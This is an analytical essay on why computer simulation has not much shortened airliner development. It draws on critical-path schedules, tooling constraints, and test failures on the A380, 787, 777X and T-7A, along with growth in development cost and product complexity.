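The longest chain is 12 months of product definition, then 24 months of wind-tunnel work, a nine-month gap and 28 months of flight testing. That adds up to 73 months, one more than the study's baseline. The 2022 cuts reduce wind-tunnel work to about 3.5 months and flight testing to about 11, which brings the total to a little over 35. The same method comes within about a month of all six published totals that include test development, so the model very probably calculated them this way.

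But the chain leaves out the tools. If the program took 36 months, the manufacturer would deliver a certified aircraft six months before its engineers finished the detailed design and 18 months before the factory had all its tools. This is an inference from the figures of Spitz and colleagues. They did not point it out, but they recommended that future work on the model include critical path analysis.

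In the baseline, tooling ends 19 months before flight testing, so it does not affect the program's end date. Once the test chain shrinks by more than 19 months, tooling finishes last and sets the end date, so further cuts to testing save no time. Even with the most optimistic estimates for wind-tunnel and flight testing, the program could not finish before month 54, about a quarter sooner than in the baseline.

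A finish in month 54 would also mean delivering the aircraft on the day the last tool was ready. In the baseline, 19 months pass between the end of tooling and the end of the program, and flying takes about 12 of them. If simulation cut the flying by 61.2 percent and the other seven months stayed the same, the program would take about 66 months. That is close to the study's cautious result of 64, which was calculated differently. The program could be shorter if workers assembled more of the first aircraft while others were still finishing the tools.

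Because of tooling, only the first 19 months saved on wind-tunnel work and flight testing would shorten the 73-month program. The usable share, p in Amdahl's law, is therefore 26 percent, and the maximum speedup is about 1.35. Counting all 52 months of that work would misleadingly raise p to 71 percent and the maximum speedup to about 3.5. An infinitely fast tool would then cut the program to 21 months, which is less than product definition takes by itself.

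### Why hours are a poor guide

In the baseline, wind-tunnel work takes about 329,000 hours and initial tooling takes 14.7 million. Cutting wind-tunnel work by 85.5 percent saves about 281,000 hours, less than 2 percent of the tooling hours, but shortens the longest chain by more than 20 months. Saving the same number of hours on tooling would get the tools ready about three weeks earlier but would not get the aircraft ready any sooner, because tooling has float in the baseline.

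When phases overlap, shortening one can also save less time overall than it appears to. One of the design groups thought it could halve the time for product definition, from 24 months to 12. But wind-tunnel work starts when product definition is half complete, so it would start in month 6 instead of month 12, and the program would finish only six months earlier. The manufacturers also hoped to reduce the flying for a new design from 12 months to between eight and ten. If they achieved both aims, the baseline would fall from 73 months to between 63 and 65. Even manufacturers who were optimistic about computers were therefore aiming for improvements that would have saved about an eighth of the schedule.

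The rebuilt timeline also has a weakness, because under the study's rules no task has to wait for detailed design to end. Even if engineers finished all 6.5 million hours of it instantly, the aircraft would not arrive any earlier. In a real program, a factory cannot make a part without its drawings, so faster detailed design should save some time. The model also has no rule that tools must be ready before the aircraft flies, which is how it could produce a total of 36 months. The manufacturers stressed that every aircraft is different and that a generic schedule would not fit any of them exactly. Month 54 is therefore an estimate of the limit, and a real program might reach it earlier or later. Still, the 36-month result is inconsistent with the study's own durations.

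### How far tooling could shrink

Tooling includes the fixtures that hold parts in place, the tools for making the structure, tubing and electrical cables, and the equipment for assembling and checking the complete aircraft. People also have to program the cutting machines and write instructions for the workers. A wider wing may need a larger factory floor.

To finish the program in 36 months, the manufacturer would have to complete the tooling in less than 18 months instead of 36. The most ambitious target manufacturers gave Spitz and colleagues was a 12 percent cut in tooling hours. If time fell in proportion, tooling would end around month 50 instead of month 54.

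Computers can help with some of this work. The manufacturers planned to simulate factory processes and how small errors in part sizes add up. Faster programming or tool design would also let tooling finish earlier if the rest of the tooling work was waiting for it. However, someone still has to build the tools, install them and make them work.

Manufacturers could also save time by starting tooling earlier. In the study's timeline, tooling starts when product definition is 75 percent complete, before the outer shape is final. Starting even sooner would increase the risk of building tools for a shape that later changes, and the rework could take more time than the early start saved. If simulation made engineers more confident in the shape, it could reduce that risk and shorten the schedule, but the study's model leaves this out.

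A manufacturer can also reuse tools. Boeing could use some of the 727's fuselage tools for the later 757, but they were wearing out and it had to replace many of them. Airbus had only two basic fuselage cross-sections at the time, whereas every Boeing model was different, so Airbus probably had more opportunity to reuse fuselage tools. Neither company could reuse tools for a completely new wing.

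Car makers face a similar limit. Alexander estimates that press tools for body panels take two or three years, which implies that faster crash or airflow analysis alone could not bring a new body into production much sooner. It could help if it let the company settle the styling earlier, because the toolmakers wait for that decision.

### What Boeing gained on the 777

Before the Boeing 777, engineers often discovered gaps and overlaps between parts late in development. Correcting one could mean checking how the parts fitted, redesigning the fasteners, defining a new part, revising the drawings, and reworking parts and tools the factory had already made. On the 777, Boeing used its digital model to find such conflicts before releasing the designs for production. It also divided the design work into six stages and used the first four to create a complete, integrated design.

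These changes saved money and improved quality but had little effect on the length of the design cycle. Under its new test program, Boeing tested the aircraft's systems for almost 6,000 hours in an integration laboratory, nearly 4,000 of them before the first flight, and the flight controls for about 6,500 hours on a separate rig. These laboratories relied heavily on simulation to reduce physical testing. Spitz and colleagues concluded that this process also became more efficient and cheaper but apparently no shorter, which they attributed largely to the aircraft's greater technical complexity.

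Boeing also wanted permission for the twin-engine 777 to fly routes far from the nearest airport as soon as it was certified. According to the study's sources, this added about 2,000 hours of test flying. At 30 to 50 hours a month, that would take one aircraft 40 to 67 months, though the flying was divided among the test fleet. Better digital drawings could do little to reduce this flying time.

The critical path is a plausible explanation for the rest. A part that does not fit costs money wherever it is in the aircraft, but it delays the program only if the next critical task needs it before anyone can correct it. Most of the thousands of conflicts that engineers removed from the digital model would probably have cost money without delaying delivery. Boeing's engineers also had to complete more of the design before releasing it, which may have used up some of the time saved on rework.

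Spitz and colleagues' conclusion about the schedule is a judgment, since nobody can observe how long the 777 would have taken without digital design. The program took longer than those of the A320 and the 747, but it finished on time. Finding ill-fitting parts early may have helped Boeing avoid late problems that would have delayed the program, in which case digital design made the schedule more reliable rather than shorter.

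Boeing had good reason to use the tools even if they saved no time. Spitz and colleagues estimated that development typically accounts for 15 percent of an aircraft program's costs and production for 85 percent. A part that fits the first time saves money on every aircraft the factory builds.

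## Faults that only physical tests revealed

Planners usually count an analysis as finished once the computer produces an answer. Engineers still need to know whether the answer is right, and with a new design they may find out only by testing the real thing. Simulation has replaced a good deal of testing, mostly where the physics is familiar. Elsewhere, engineers tend to find its errors late, after the factory has built tools and aircraft, and one such error can delay a project by more months than faster analysis saved.

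### What CFD replaced

In June 2003 Boeing (2003) said that it had tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for the 767, about 25 years earlier, and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 7E7, the future 787. Boeing (2004) said that it had tested as many as 60 wings in the past and would need fewer than a dozen this time. Boeing engineers and supercomputing advocates often quote a later count of 77 wings for the 767 and 11 for the 787. The counts probably differ in what they treat as a separate wing, but all three imply a reduction of at least three-quarters.

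Boeing credited CFD, which let its engineers compare many shapes on the computer and build wind-tunnel models of only the promising ones. The announcements were publicity for an aircraft that Boeing was trying to sell, but the later count suggests that Boeing kept to the plan.

Wind tunnels remained busy despite simulation. Boeing (2004) planned more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time for the 7E7, enough to keep one tunnel running day and night for 20 months. According to Raj's *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, the F-22 fighter took more than 40,000 hours, and the later F-35 had taken more than 48,000 since 2002, at 18 facilities. Fighters maneuver much harder than airliners, so engineers have more conditions to test.

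The smaller number of wings may not have saved much calendar time either. A workshop can make several models in parallel, so testing fewer wings in each round does not necessarily reduce the number of rounds. Boeing planned to test four wings in its first round of high-speed tests. If later rounds were the same size, a dozen wings would take three rounds, the same number NASA assumed in its 1998 model.

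Skipping a round would save time. Boeing (2014) noted in slides on its defense projects that making wind-tunnel models and waiting for a free tunnel often set the pace. According to the same slides, better computers and software improved efficiency 24,000 times per CFD solution, on a grid 20 times finer. But faster solutions did not automatically give designers more rounds. Raj (2022) recalls that at an engineers' celebration in 1991, someone asked how many more design cycles advanced CFD would have allowed on the YF-22, the prototype of the F-22, and was told zero.

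### Why cruise is easier to calculate than landing

In cruise, air follows the surface of the wing almost to the back edge, which engineers call attached flow. The turbulence stays in a thin layer next to the skin and behaves much as it does on simple shapes that researchers have measured for decades. For landing, the pilot extends slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, and raises the nose. Air passes through the gaps between the slats, wing and flaps, and the wake of one runs into the next. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flow breaks away from it and forms large, unsteady eddies. This flow separation determines how slowly the aircraft can fly before it stalls, and therefore how much runway it needs.

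The Navier-Stokes equations of fluid motion describe both situations. But turbulent eddies range from roughly the size of the wing down to a fraction of a millimeter, and calculating them all would take far too long. Most aircraft engineers therefore use RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes), a method that calculates only the average flow.

Averaging creates a problem of its own. Suppose u and v are the air's velocities in two directions. Each consists of an average, U or V, plus a fluctuation, u′ or v′. The equations contain products of velocities, and the average of such a product is

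average(uv) = UV + average(u′v′)

Each fluctuation averages to zero, but their product generally does not, because the two are usually correlated. RANS does not calculate the fluctuations, so engineers have to estimate the last term with a turbulence model, a set of formulas with constants fitted to experiments. The formulas work well for attached flow but are much less reliable for separated flow, which depends on large eddies that differ from one shape to another.

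Raj describes how engineers ran the same software with several turbulence models to calculate the lift on a scale model of a tailless combat drone. The results varied widely once the drone's angle to the airflow exceeded 15 degrees, and none matched the wind tunnel measurements where the airflow had separated from the surface.

The grid, the set of points at which the computer calculates the flow, can also cause errors. For the F-22's tail fins, a coarse grid gave pressure fluctuations much smaller than those measured in the wind tunnel. A finer grid, which captured the fins' slightly rounded front edges, gave results that agreed with the measurements. Without the wind-tunnel tests, the engineers might not have known that the first answer was wrong. Raj writes that a typical aircraft program has too little time and money to search for the best grid.

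The limits of RANS were already clear in 2014. The *CFD Vision 2030 Study*, written for NASA by Slotnick, Khodadoust, Alonso and colleagues (2014), found that separated flow had "confined reliable use of CFD to a small region of the flight envelope", the range of speeds, altitudes and maneuvers in which an aircraft flies. A decade later, Raj judged that RANS had become much cheaper and quicker to use on complete aircraft, but that its results for complex flows had not become much more credible. He doubted that it would ever be fully effective.

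A newer method, large-eddy simulation, calculates the large eddies directly and models only the small ones. At an international workshop on high-lift prediction in 2022, it gave more consistent results near the stall than RANS, and graphics processors have since made it more practical. Raj considers it the more promising option for the medium term, though it still needs better grids and better models of the smallest eddies. Calculating every eddy would remove the need for a turbulence model. According to the estimate he uses, this will not be feasible even for a single airliner wing until about 2080 if computers keep improving at their historical rate, though better algorithms could bring that date forward.

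Manufacturers therefore still test models of new airliners in low-speed wind tunnels early in development. Boeing began such tests of the 777X on December 5, 2013, less than three weeks after launching the program, using a model about 14 feet long on which engineers could try different flap and slat settings.

### How a fault becomes a delay

Structural analysis has a similar weakness. Engineers adjust a finite element model until it agrees with tests of earlier aircraft, which makes it reliable for designs that resemble them. If a new design uses another material, a much larger part or a new type of joint, engineers can no longer tell from the old tests how large the model's error is, even though the model still produces a precise number.

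The manufacturer tests small specimens and single components early. But some loads arise only when the parts work together, so engineers can't do the first full check until they have a nearly complete airframe. By then the factory has made its tools, and more aircraft are on the assembly line. If the test result differs from the prediction, engineers have to find out why, design a repair, show that it works, and change the parts, the drawings, sometimes the tools, and every aircraft already built.

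Suppose simulation saves a program one week on each of 24 tasks on the critical path, or 24 weeks in total. Then a test reveals a weak joint. Engineers need three weeks to find the cause and six to design a repair. Suppliers take six weeks to make the parts, mechanics take six to install them, and repeating the test takes three. Because these steps happen one after another, they delay the program by 24 weeks, which is all the time simulation saved.

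The example favors simulation because it assumes that all 24 tasks are on the critical path. If only a third of the tasks engineers speed up are on it, they need to save a week on each of 72 tasks to make up for the delay caused by the joint. A fault found in a late test, by contrast, is likely to delay all the remaining work.

Preventing most faults may not be enough to prevent a delay. If an airframe had 1,000 details, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being too weak without anyone knowing, the chance that at least one was too weak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. If better simulation halved the risk for every detail, that chance would fall only to 39 percent.

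### The A380 wing

Regulators require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service. On February 14, 2006, Airbus pulled the wings of an A380 test airframe upward to check this. A wing broke between the two engines at about 1.45 times the expected load, roughly 3 percent below the requirement.

Airbus argued that such a small difference showed how accurate its finite element model was. That is a fair point, but Airbus had designed the wing with so little spare strength that a small error was enough for it to fail. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3 percent, a wing designed to break at exactly 1.5 will fail the test half the time. With 3 percent more strength it fails about 16 percent of the time, and with 6 percent more, about 2 percent. Extra strength adds weight that the aircraft carries on every flight, so it can make sense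 to accept some risk of failing the test and fix the wing if necessary.

Airbus added only about 30 kilograms of reinforcement, and regulators certified the aircraft that December without requiring Airbus to break another wing. No delay in deliveries has been traced to the wing. Wiring problems were already holding up the program, so Airbus had time to strengthen the wing.

Boeing had been slightly luckier or more cautious with the 777, whose wing broke at 1.54 times the expected load in 1995. Both predictions were good, and both wings were mainly aluminum, which the two companies had used for decades.

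Physical tests can miss faults too. In early 2012, more than four years after the A380 entered service, inspectors found cracks in the brackets that join its wing ribs to the skin. Airbus traced them to the choice of alloy and to stresses from assembly, and had to repair aircraft that airlines were already flying.

### The 787 wing joint

The 787's wings and fuselage are mainly carbon fiber, so Boeing had fewer earlier airliners to learn from. In late May 2009, engineers bent the wings of a test airframe and found damage where the upper wing skin meets the fuselage. Long stiffeners called stringers run along the inside of the skin and end at this joint. The stress at their ends was higher than Boeing's computer model had predicted, and layers of the composite began to separate.

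This kind of fault is hard to predict in composites. Their fibers are strong along each layer, but only resin holds one layer to the next. A model of a whole aircraft usually treats the skin as a thin sheet, which is accurate enough for bending but leaves out most of the stress between layers. To capture that stress, engineers have to identify the critical details first and then model each one much more finely.

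On June 23 Boeing postponed the first flight, planned for June 30. Its engineers designed new fittings for 34 places along the joint, and mechanics had to install them inside wings that were already complete. Boeing repeated the test on November 30, and the aircraft first flew on December 15, 24 weeks late. The company moved its target for the first delivery from the first quarter of 2010 to the fourth, a delay of about nine months.

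In August 2010 a Rolls-Royce engine for the 787 failed on a test stand, and Boeing postponed the first delivery to early 2011, saying that it could not get an engine in time. That November an electrical fire broke out during a test flight. Boeing changed the design of a power panel and its software, and postponed the delivery again, to the third quarter of 2011.

These three postponements add up to about 18 months, just under half of the 787's 40-month delay. Faults found in tests probably account for less than that, because Boeing was also correcting poor workmanship during that time. Most of the earlier delay came from Boeing's outsourcing.

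### The 777X

Wicho (2026) recounts in *Un resumen de los problemas que ha tenido el Boeing 777X* that Boeing's board wanted the 777X as a fast answer to the Airbus A350-1000. Much of the fuselage was familiar, but the new engine, the GE9X, is the largest ever used on an airliner.

The engine caused the first long delay. In 2019 GE found that a compressor part was wearing out too quickly and had to redesign it, which delayed the first flight by about seven months, from mid-2019 to January 2020. In September 2019 the fuselage of a test airframe split at about 99 percent of the required load, which was 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Boeing said the split would not affect the schedule.

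In August 2024, after a test flight of the Boeing 777X, engineers found a broken thrust link, one of the parts that carry the engine's push to the aircraft. They then found cracks in the links of other 777X test aircraft. Boeing stopped flying the 777X until January 2025.

*The Largest Commercial Jet Engine On Earth* (Gracias, 2026) attributes the aircraft's seven-year delay to faults that only physical tests revealed, but Boeing's own explanations suggest otherwise.

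| Date of announcement | New target for first delivery | Main reasons Boeing gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Early 2021 | Engine redesign |
| July 2020 | 2022 | The pandemic and certification |
| January 2021 | Late 2023 | Certification requirements and weak demand |
| April 2022 | 2025 | More time for certification |
| October 2024 | 2026 | The pause in flight tests, other development problems and a strike |
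| October 2025 | 2027 | More time for certification |

Problems with the compressor and the thrust links together interrupted flying for about a year. The remaining years of delay have more to do with the regulator's demands and the pandemic, although some of the regulator's reasons were faults found in testing. During a test flight in December 2020, the 777X's nose pitched without a command from the pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited this in May 2021 when it told Boeing the aircraft was not ready for certification flights.

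A manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for its own purposes long before certification testing begins. For most tests to count toward the type certificate, the FAA must first issue a type inspection authorization, which lets its own pilots and engineers take part. Boeing received the first one for the 777X in July 2024, almost four and a half years after the first flight. The FAA has since authorized the tests in stages, and Boeing has to show that the relevant systems are mature before each stage. This reduces the risk of testing a design that later changes, but one unresolved fault can keep a whole group of tests from starting.

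The latest fault is in the GE9X's mid-seal, a part that connects the front and rear sections of the engine. GE disclosed a possible durability problem in February 2026 and said in April that it had found the cause. According to KSL, GE's chief financial officer, Rahul Ghai, said in September that tests had shown the seal was less durable than expected. GE had redesigned the seal, begun shipping engines with the new part, and expected FAA approval within a few months.

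The seal affects the ETOPS tests, which are among the last. ETOPS is the permission to fly a twin-engine aircraft on routes far from an airport. The day before Ghai spoke, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told the same investor conference that Boeing could not start these tests until a certification plan for the seal was complete. Ghai said that Boeing could use the existing seal for the approvals it needed before ETOPS testing. Both statements can be true if the FAA wanted an agreed plan before the tests but did not insist on the new seal. Vasile reported that GE had to do more testing than planned and that some of the work might run into 2027.

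Earlier in 2026 Ortberg said the timing of the ETOPS tests was unknown but would not affect deliveries, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*. By November Aviation Week expected certification to slip again, and noted that Boeing, the FAA and GE were not discussing it. Neither Boeing nor GE has said how many months of delay the seal might cause. Emirates' estimate for its first aircraft moved by about half a year that autumn, but the seal may not be the only reason.

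Boeing also has to modify 777Xs that it built before testing was complete. In 2026, as Boeing was preparing to bring them up to the final design, Emirates said it would refuse the first ten airframes built for it (Aviation Week, *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s*). Building aircraft before certification usually gets them to customers sooner, but if the design keeps changing, the factory ends up with a stock of aircraft that need rework.

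### Why an engine has to run

By 2024 Fehrm and colleagues considered engine development the longest and riskiest part of a new airliner program. One reason is that many engine faults develop slowly. Metal expands and contracts with each flight, and small cracks grow a little each time. Hot parts stretch and corrode, and others wear as they rub together. An engine can perform perfectly when new and still have a part that will fail after 2,000 flights.

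Engineers calculate how long parts will last, but small errors in the inputs greatly change the result. By a common rule of thumb, a turbine blade that runs 15°C hotter than planned lasts about half as long. At 1,000°C, that is a temperature error of 1.5 percent, which would be excellent accuracy in most simulations.

Engineers can also speed up the test itself. US rules for early ETOPS approval require an engine to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and they leave out most of the cruise because it does less damage than takeoff. But the metal still needs time to heat up and cool down, and a faster computer does not shorten that time. If each simulated flight takes 20 minutes, 3,000 of them take 1,000 hours. A test stand that runs 16 hours a day would need about nine weeks, not counting inspections and repairs.

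If a part fails after 2,500 simulated flights, its replacement starts again at zero. Running several engines at once does not remove this delay, because testing three engines for 1,000 flights each shows little about what happens to one engine after 3,000.

Before the FAA certified the GE9X in September 2020, GE had run nine test engines for nearly 5,000 hours and 8,000 cycles, each cycle representing a flight. The engines averaged fewer than 900 cycles each, perhaps a year and a half of long-haul service. GE disclosed the seal problem more than five years after certification, which suggests that such faults can stay hidden through years of testing.

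### A digitally designed trainer

The T-7A, a jet that the US Air Force will use to train fighter pilots, is often cited as proof that digital design works. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab developed it from a detailed three-dimensional model that they shared with the factory. The first aircraft flew in December 2016, about three years after design work began. Boeing said that workers needed 80 percent fewer hours to assemble it than a traditional aircraft, and that far more parts were right the first time.

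The Air Force ordered the T-7A in 2018 and planned to have the first group ready for training in 2024, but later moved that date to 2027. Some of the delay came from late parts and disagreements over the contract, but tests also revealed faults that the digital model had not. At steep angles to the airflow, the aircraft tended to rock from side to side, which happens when the flow separates from the wings. Boeing had to change the flight-control software.

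The ejection seat was harder to fix. The Air Force wanted it to be safe for a wider range of body sizes than older trainers allowed, including smaller women. Engineers fired seats with dummies from a rocket sled and found that pilots risked concussion and could also be injured when the parachute opened. They had to change the escape system and test it again.

Boeing built the T-7A prototypes quickly, but the two aircraft it flew for the competition did not have to meet every requirement for a trainer in service. The program takes nine years from the 2018 order to 2027. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called digital engineering "over-hyped" and estimated that it saves about 20 percent in time and cost. That is a useful saving on a program of this size, but far less than the halving many people once expected.

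### Faults that simulation prevented

A list of faults found in tests is unfair to simulation because it leaves out the weak parts that engineers found on the computer and changed the same week, with no delay to announce. Simulation spared Boeing from building dozens of wings for the 787, many of which would have been bad, and engineers found some of the 777's ill-fitting parts on the computer much earlier than a physical mock-up would have revealed them. Raj quotes the turbulence researcher Peter Bradshaw, who wrote in 1987 that modern methods calculate almost all flows more accurately than "the best informed guess", even if they cannot replace experiments.

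The structural tests also support the view that the calculations were good. The A380 wing broke 3 percent below the required load, the 777 wing broke 3 percent above it, and the 777X fuselage failed within about 1 percent of it. If the calculations had been poor, the results would have varied much more. In 1992, the wing of the C-17 military transport failed at 1.28 times the expected load, which was 15 percent below the requirement.

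A proper comparison would count the serious faults in programs from before and after engineers adopted simulation, and allow for how unusual each design was. Manufacturers do not publish such counts. Without simulation, the 787's engineers would very likely have found more faults late, and perhaps could not have built the aircraft at all.

Preventing faults through simulation shortens a program only if fewer faults than before remain for physical tests to find. The A380, 787 and A350 all ran late, although faults found in tests caused only part of the delay. Simulation seems to have made each part less risky, but manufacturers also took on more parts they had little experience with. The 787's weak point was a composite joint, and the 777X's most persistent problems have been in the largest engine GE has ever built. In both cases, engineers had little data from earlier aircraft to check their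 models against.

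## How the saved effort went into more complex products

If a tool speeds up every task but the product needs proportionally more tasks, the program takes as long as before. The engineers who designed the 787 could analyze a wing far faster than those who designed the 747 in the 1960s, but they also had to design an airframe made largely of carbon fiber and get millions of lines of software to work together. Much of the effort that simulation saved may therefore have gone into more complex products. Development costs support this explanation, but nobody knows how long the same aircraft would have taken to develop without simulation.

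### Counting complexity

Engineers can measure a product's complexity by counting its parts, its lines of software, or the variants a customer can order. They can also count its requirements, which state what the product must do, and its interfaces, where two parts touch or exchange force, heat, power or data. The table gives commonly cited figures, mostly from manufacturers, which do not all count the same way.

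| Product | Parts | Lines of software |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 (1970) | 6 million | – |
| Boeing 747-400 (1989) | – | 400,000 |
| Boeing 777 (1995) | 3 million | 4 million |
| Airbus A380 (2007) | 4 million | – |
| Boeing 787 (2011) | 2.3 million | 6.5 million |
| GM cars (1981) | – | 50,000, for engine control |
| Premium car (2009) | About 30,000 | 100 million |

The number of parts in Boeing's large airliners has fallen since the 747, partly because one molded carbon-fiber section replaces many aluminum sheets and thousands of fasteners, while the amount of software has grown more than tenfold. A premium car in 2009 had about 15 times as much software as a 787, but it was not nearly 15 times as difficult to develop, because much of a car's software runs its entertainment and navigation systems, and aviation regulators require far more checking of each line.

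Part counts also depend on how a part is defined. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, estimated that an infantry fighting vehicle has at least 30,000 parts, of at most 15,500 different kinds. Eremenko and Wiedenman (2011), in *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)*, explained that this estimate treated each cable or circuit board as one part and left out software.

The number of interfaces in a product can grow faster than the number of parts, because n parts can form up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 20 parts can form 190, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the possible interfaces. The same applies to options. Spitz and colleagues reported that Boeing designed about 200 standard options into the 777 from the start, to avoid late changes for individual airlines. Checking every pair of those options would mean about 19,900 checks.

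Most pairs of parts never interact. If each part connects to six neighbors, a product with n parts has 3n interfaces, so doubling the parts only doubles the interfaces. Engineers try to keep the number of interfaces that low by dividing the product into modules with few connections between them. But heat, vibration and electrical interference can link parts that nobody meant to connect, and engineers may not notice until they put the systems together.

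Olivier de Weck, an MIT engineering professor, collected data on the 777's electrical power system from its supplier, Hamilton Sundstrand. The system had only 33 major components but about 1,500 requirements, and engineers made about 300 change requests over five years of work. In *Future of Systems Engineering* (2015), de Weck also described a computer model of a project with 3,000 requirements. The simulated project took about 42 months if nothing changed and 70 months with a realistic number of changes, which also raised its cost from $27.9 million to $51.9 million. The real power system had half as many requirements and still took 60 months, so the number of requirements alone is a poor predictor of development time.

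### A simple model of development time

The link between complexity and time can be written as

time = work ÷ (productivity × staff)

Suppose an aircraft requires 60,000 tasks of equal size. A company has 1,000 engineers, who each complete one task a month, so the program takes 60 months. If simulation doubles their productivity, the same aircraft would take 30 months. But if the next aircraft requires 120,000 tasks, it will take 60 months again. The engineers would have done twice as much work in the same time, but someone who looked only at the dates would see no improvement.

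According to the formula, the company could get back to 30 months by hiring another 1,000 engineers. In practice, hiring them would save less time. The computer scientist Fred Brooks pointed out in 1975 that when a software project adds people, experienced staff have to train them and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Suppose each member of a team loses 1 percent of their working time to each of the others. A team of 20 then does as much as 16.2 people would without interruptions, and a team of 40 does as much as 24.4. A job that takes the smaller team a year takes the larger one about eight months instead of six. Beyond about 50 people, each new member reduces the team's output.

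Real companies avoid the worst of this by splitting engineers into groups that rarely need to talk to one another, but that only works if the product can be divided the same way. Research on car projects in MIT Sloan Management Review found that companies can save some time by adding engineers, but doing so makes the organization and the tasks more complicated.

### What development costs show

The amount of work in an airliner program can't be measured directly, but it equals total effort times productivity, and inflation-adjusted development cost is a rough measure of effort. The costs below come from The Geography of Transport Systems, a transport reference site that adapted them from a 2010 book. The last column divides each cost by the time from launch to service.

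| Aircraft | Cost in 2004 dollars | Months | Average cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | $1.3 billion | 36 | $36 million |
| Boeing 747 | $3.7 billion | 45 | $82 million |
| Boeing 777 | $7.0 billion | 56 | $125 million |
| Airbus A380 | $14.4 billion | 82 | $176 million |
| Boeing 787 | $13.4 billion | 90 | $149 million |

The 787 cost about ten times as much to develop as the 707. The cost would have stayed roughly the same if computers had fully offset the extra work. If engineers became twice as productive between the two programs, the work grew about twentyfold. That estimate is probably too high, because engineers' pay rose faster than prices and some of the money went on tools and test aircraft, but the work very likely grew much faster than productivity.

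Until the 1990s, Boeing dealt with most of this growth by spending faster. The 777 cost 5.4 times as much as the 707 but took only 1.6 times as long. The 787 cost nearly twice as much as the 777, but spending per month rose only 19 percent, while development time rose 61 percent. Perhaps adding engineers no longer helped much. But the delay may also have caused part of the cost, since a company has to keep paying its engineers while a program runs late.

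The cost figures are uncertain. Spitz and colleagues put the 747's development cost at $1.2 billion at the time, or more than $5 billion in 2004 dollars. If that is right, the 777 cost at most 40 percent more than the 747, which was developed 25 years earlier, and most of the growth in cost came before the 747 and after the 777. The figure for the 787 may also leave out the part of its development that suppliers paid for.

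### DARPA's comparison with cars and chips

DARPA made a broader comparison to justify its *Adaptive Vehicle Make*, a group of research programs on designing and manufacturing military vehicles. Eremenko and Wiedenman, who managed the programs, plotted the time for design, integration and testing against complexity for aerospace vehicles, cars and computer chips. They also reported that costs had grown 8 to 12 percent a year in aerospace and 4 percent a year for cars since 1960, and had stayed roughly flat for chips since 1970.

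These rates are not adjusted for inflation, which averaged about 4 percent a year in the United States over the period. After inflation, costs rose by roughly 4 to 8 percent a year in aerospace, stayed level for cars and fell for chips. Between the 707 and the 787, airliner development costs rose by about 4.4 percent a year after inflation, near the bottom of DARPA's range for aerospace.

DARPA thought that aerospace engineers could learn from chip designers, who had coped with a huge increase in complexity. A chip designer describes what a circuit should do, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors, using many blocks that others have already tested. Aerospace engineers still designed most components separately and discovered many interactions between them late.

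The comparison depends heavily on DARPA's measure of complexity, which adds the number of parts to the number of lines of software. By the figures in the first table, the original 747 scores about 6 million for its parts alone, the 777 about 7 million and the 787 about 8.8 million. Measured complexity rose by less than half from the 747 to the 787, while development time doubled. The premium car scores 100 million, almost all of it software, so removing half its parts would barely change the score.

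The measure suits chips even less. Intel's 8088 processor of 1979 had about 29,000 transistors and the first Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million, so DARPA presumably counted each transistor as a part. But engineers design a memory cell once and copy it thousands of times, whereas each rib in a wing can have a slightly different shape. Counting these copies explains some of chip designers' apparent advantage. The measure also leaves out interfaces, requirements and how unfamiliar a design is, which probably affect development time more than the number of bolts does.

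DARPA wanted to make development five times as fast, and de Weck tested this goal with his computer model in *Feasibility of a 5x Speedup in System Development due to META Design*. In the model, DARPA's methods cut the project with 3,000 requirements from 70 months to about 16, and the 777's power system from 60 to 16. Cost fell by only about 40 percent. The result depends on favorable assumptions, including that engineers would catch 70 percent of problems early and have a library of trustworthy component models. DARPA ended the program without building the complete fighting vehicle it had planned, so nobody has tested the prediction on a product of that size.

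### Whether manufacturers had a choice

Manufacturers could have used the saved time to finish simpler products sooner, unless physics, safety rules and customers forced them to build more complex ones.

Fuel consumption provides evidence for the first explanation. In *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (2025), Hameed and Rutherford calculated how much fuel new jets burn to carry a tonne of payload one kilometer. The average fell by 43 percent between 1970 and 2024, or about 1 percent a year. An earlier study with the same title from the same research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2020), found that fuel burn fell much faster in the 1980s, by 2.8 percent a year, and then by less than 1 percent a year for two decades.

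The rapid gains of the 1980s came when airliners took about four years to develop and engineers had much weaker computers. One explanation is that engineers made the easier improvements first and had to work harder for each later one. *A Need for Speed in Aerospace and Defense*, by Mallory, Brenner and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, likewise argued that single-aisle airliners are approaching the natural limits of current designs. The averages are an imperfect measure of this because they depend on which aircraft airlines buy as well as on new designs. Progress picked up again in the 2010s, when airlines began receiving the 787, the A350 and versions of older aircraft with new engines.

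Car makers also faced demands they could not easily refuse. McKinsey's *Smartphones on wheels* lists electric drive, driver assistance and cybersecurity rules among the reasons cars now need more control units and software. Growing safety requirements also added work for both cars and airliners.

Other evidence suggests that manufacturers had some choice. *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, a set of slides by the Boeing engineer Ball (2008), showed that the number of CFD runs had risen 60-fold since about 1980. If each run had become 60 times as fast, Boeing's engineers would have spent as long on them in total as before. Ball wrote that CFD speeds up development, but the results he listed were more efficient aircraft and less wind-tunnel and flight testing. The 777's wing, for instance, was faster and 21 percent thicker than the technology of the 757 and 767 would have allowed. A thicker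 wing usually has more drag at high speed, but it can be lighter and hold more fuel. The slides listed a much shorter development cycle as a target for the future.

Raj gives a similar example from military aircraft. Engineers used a supercomputer to simulate a pressure wave moving through a jet's air intake, and saved significant weight compared with a design based on simpler analysis. However, he also recalls that advanced CFD would have allowed no extra design cycles on the YF-22, which suggests that engineers don't always turn faster calculations into more rounds of design.

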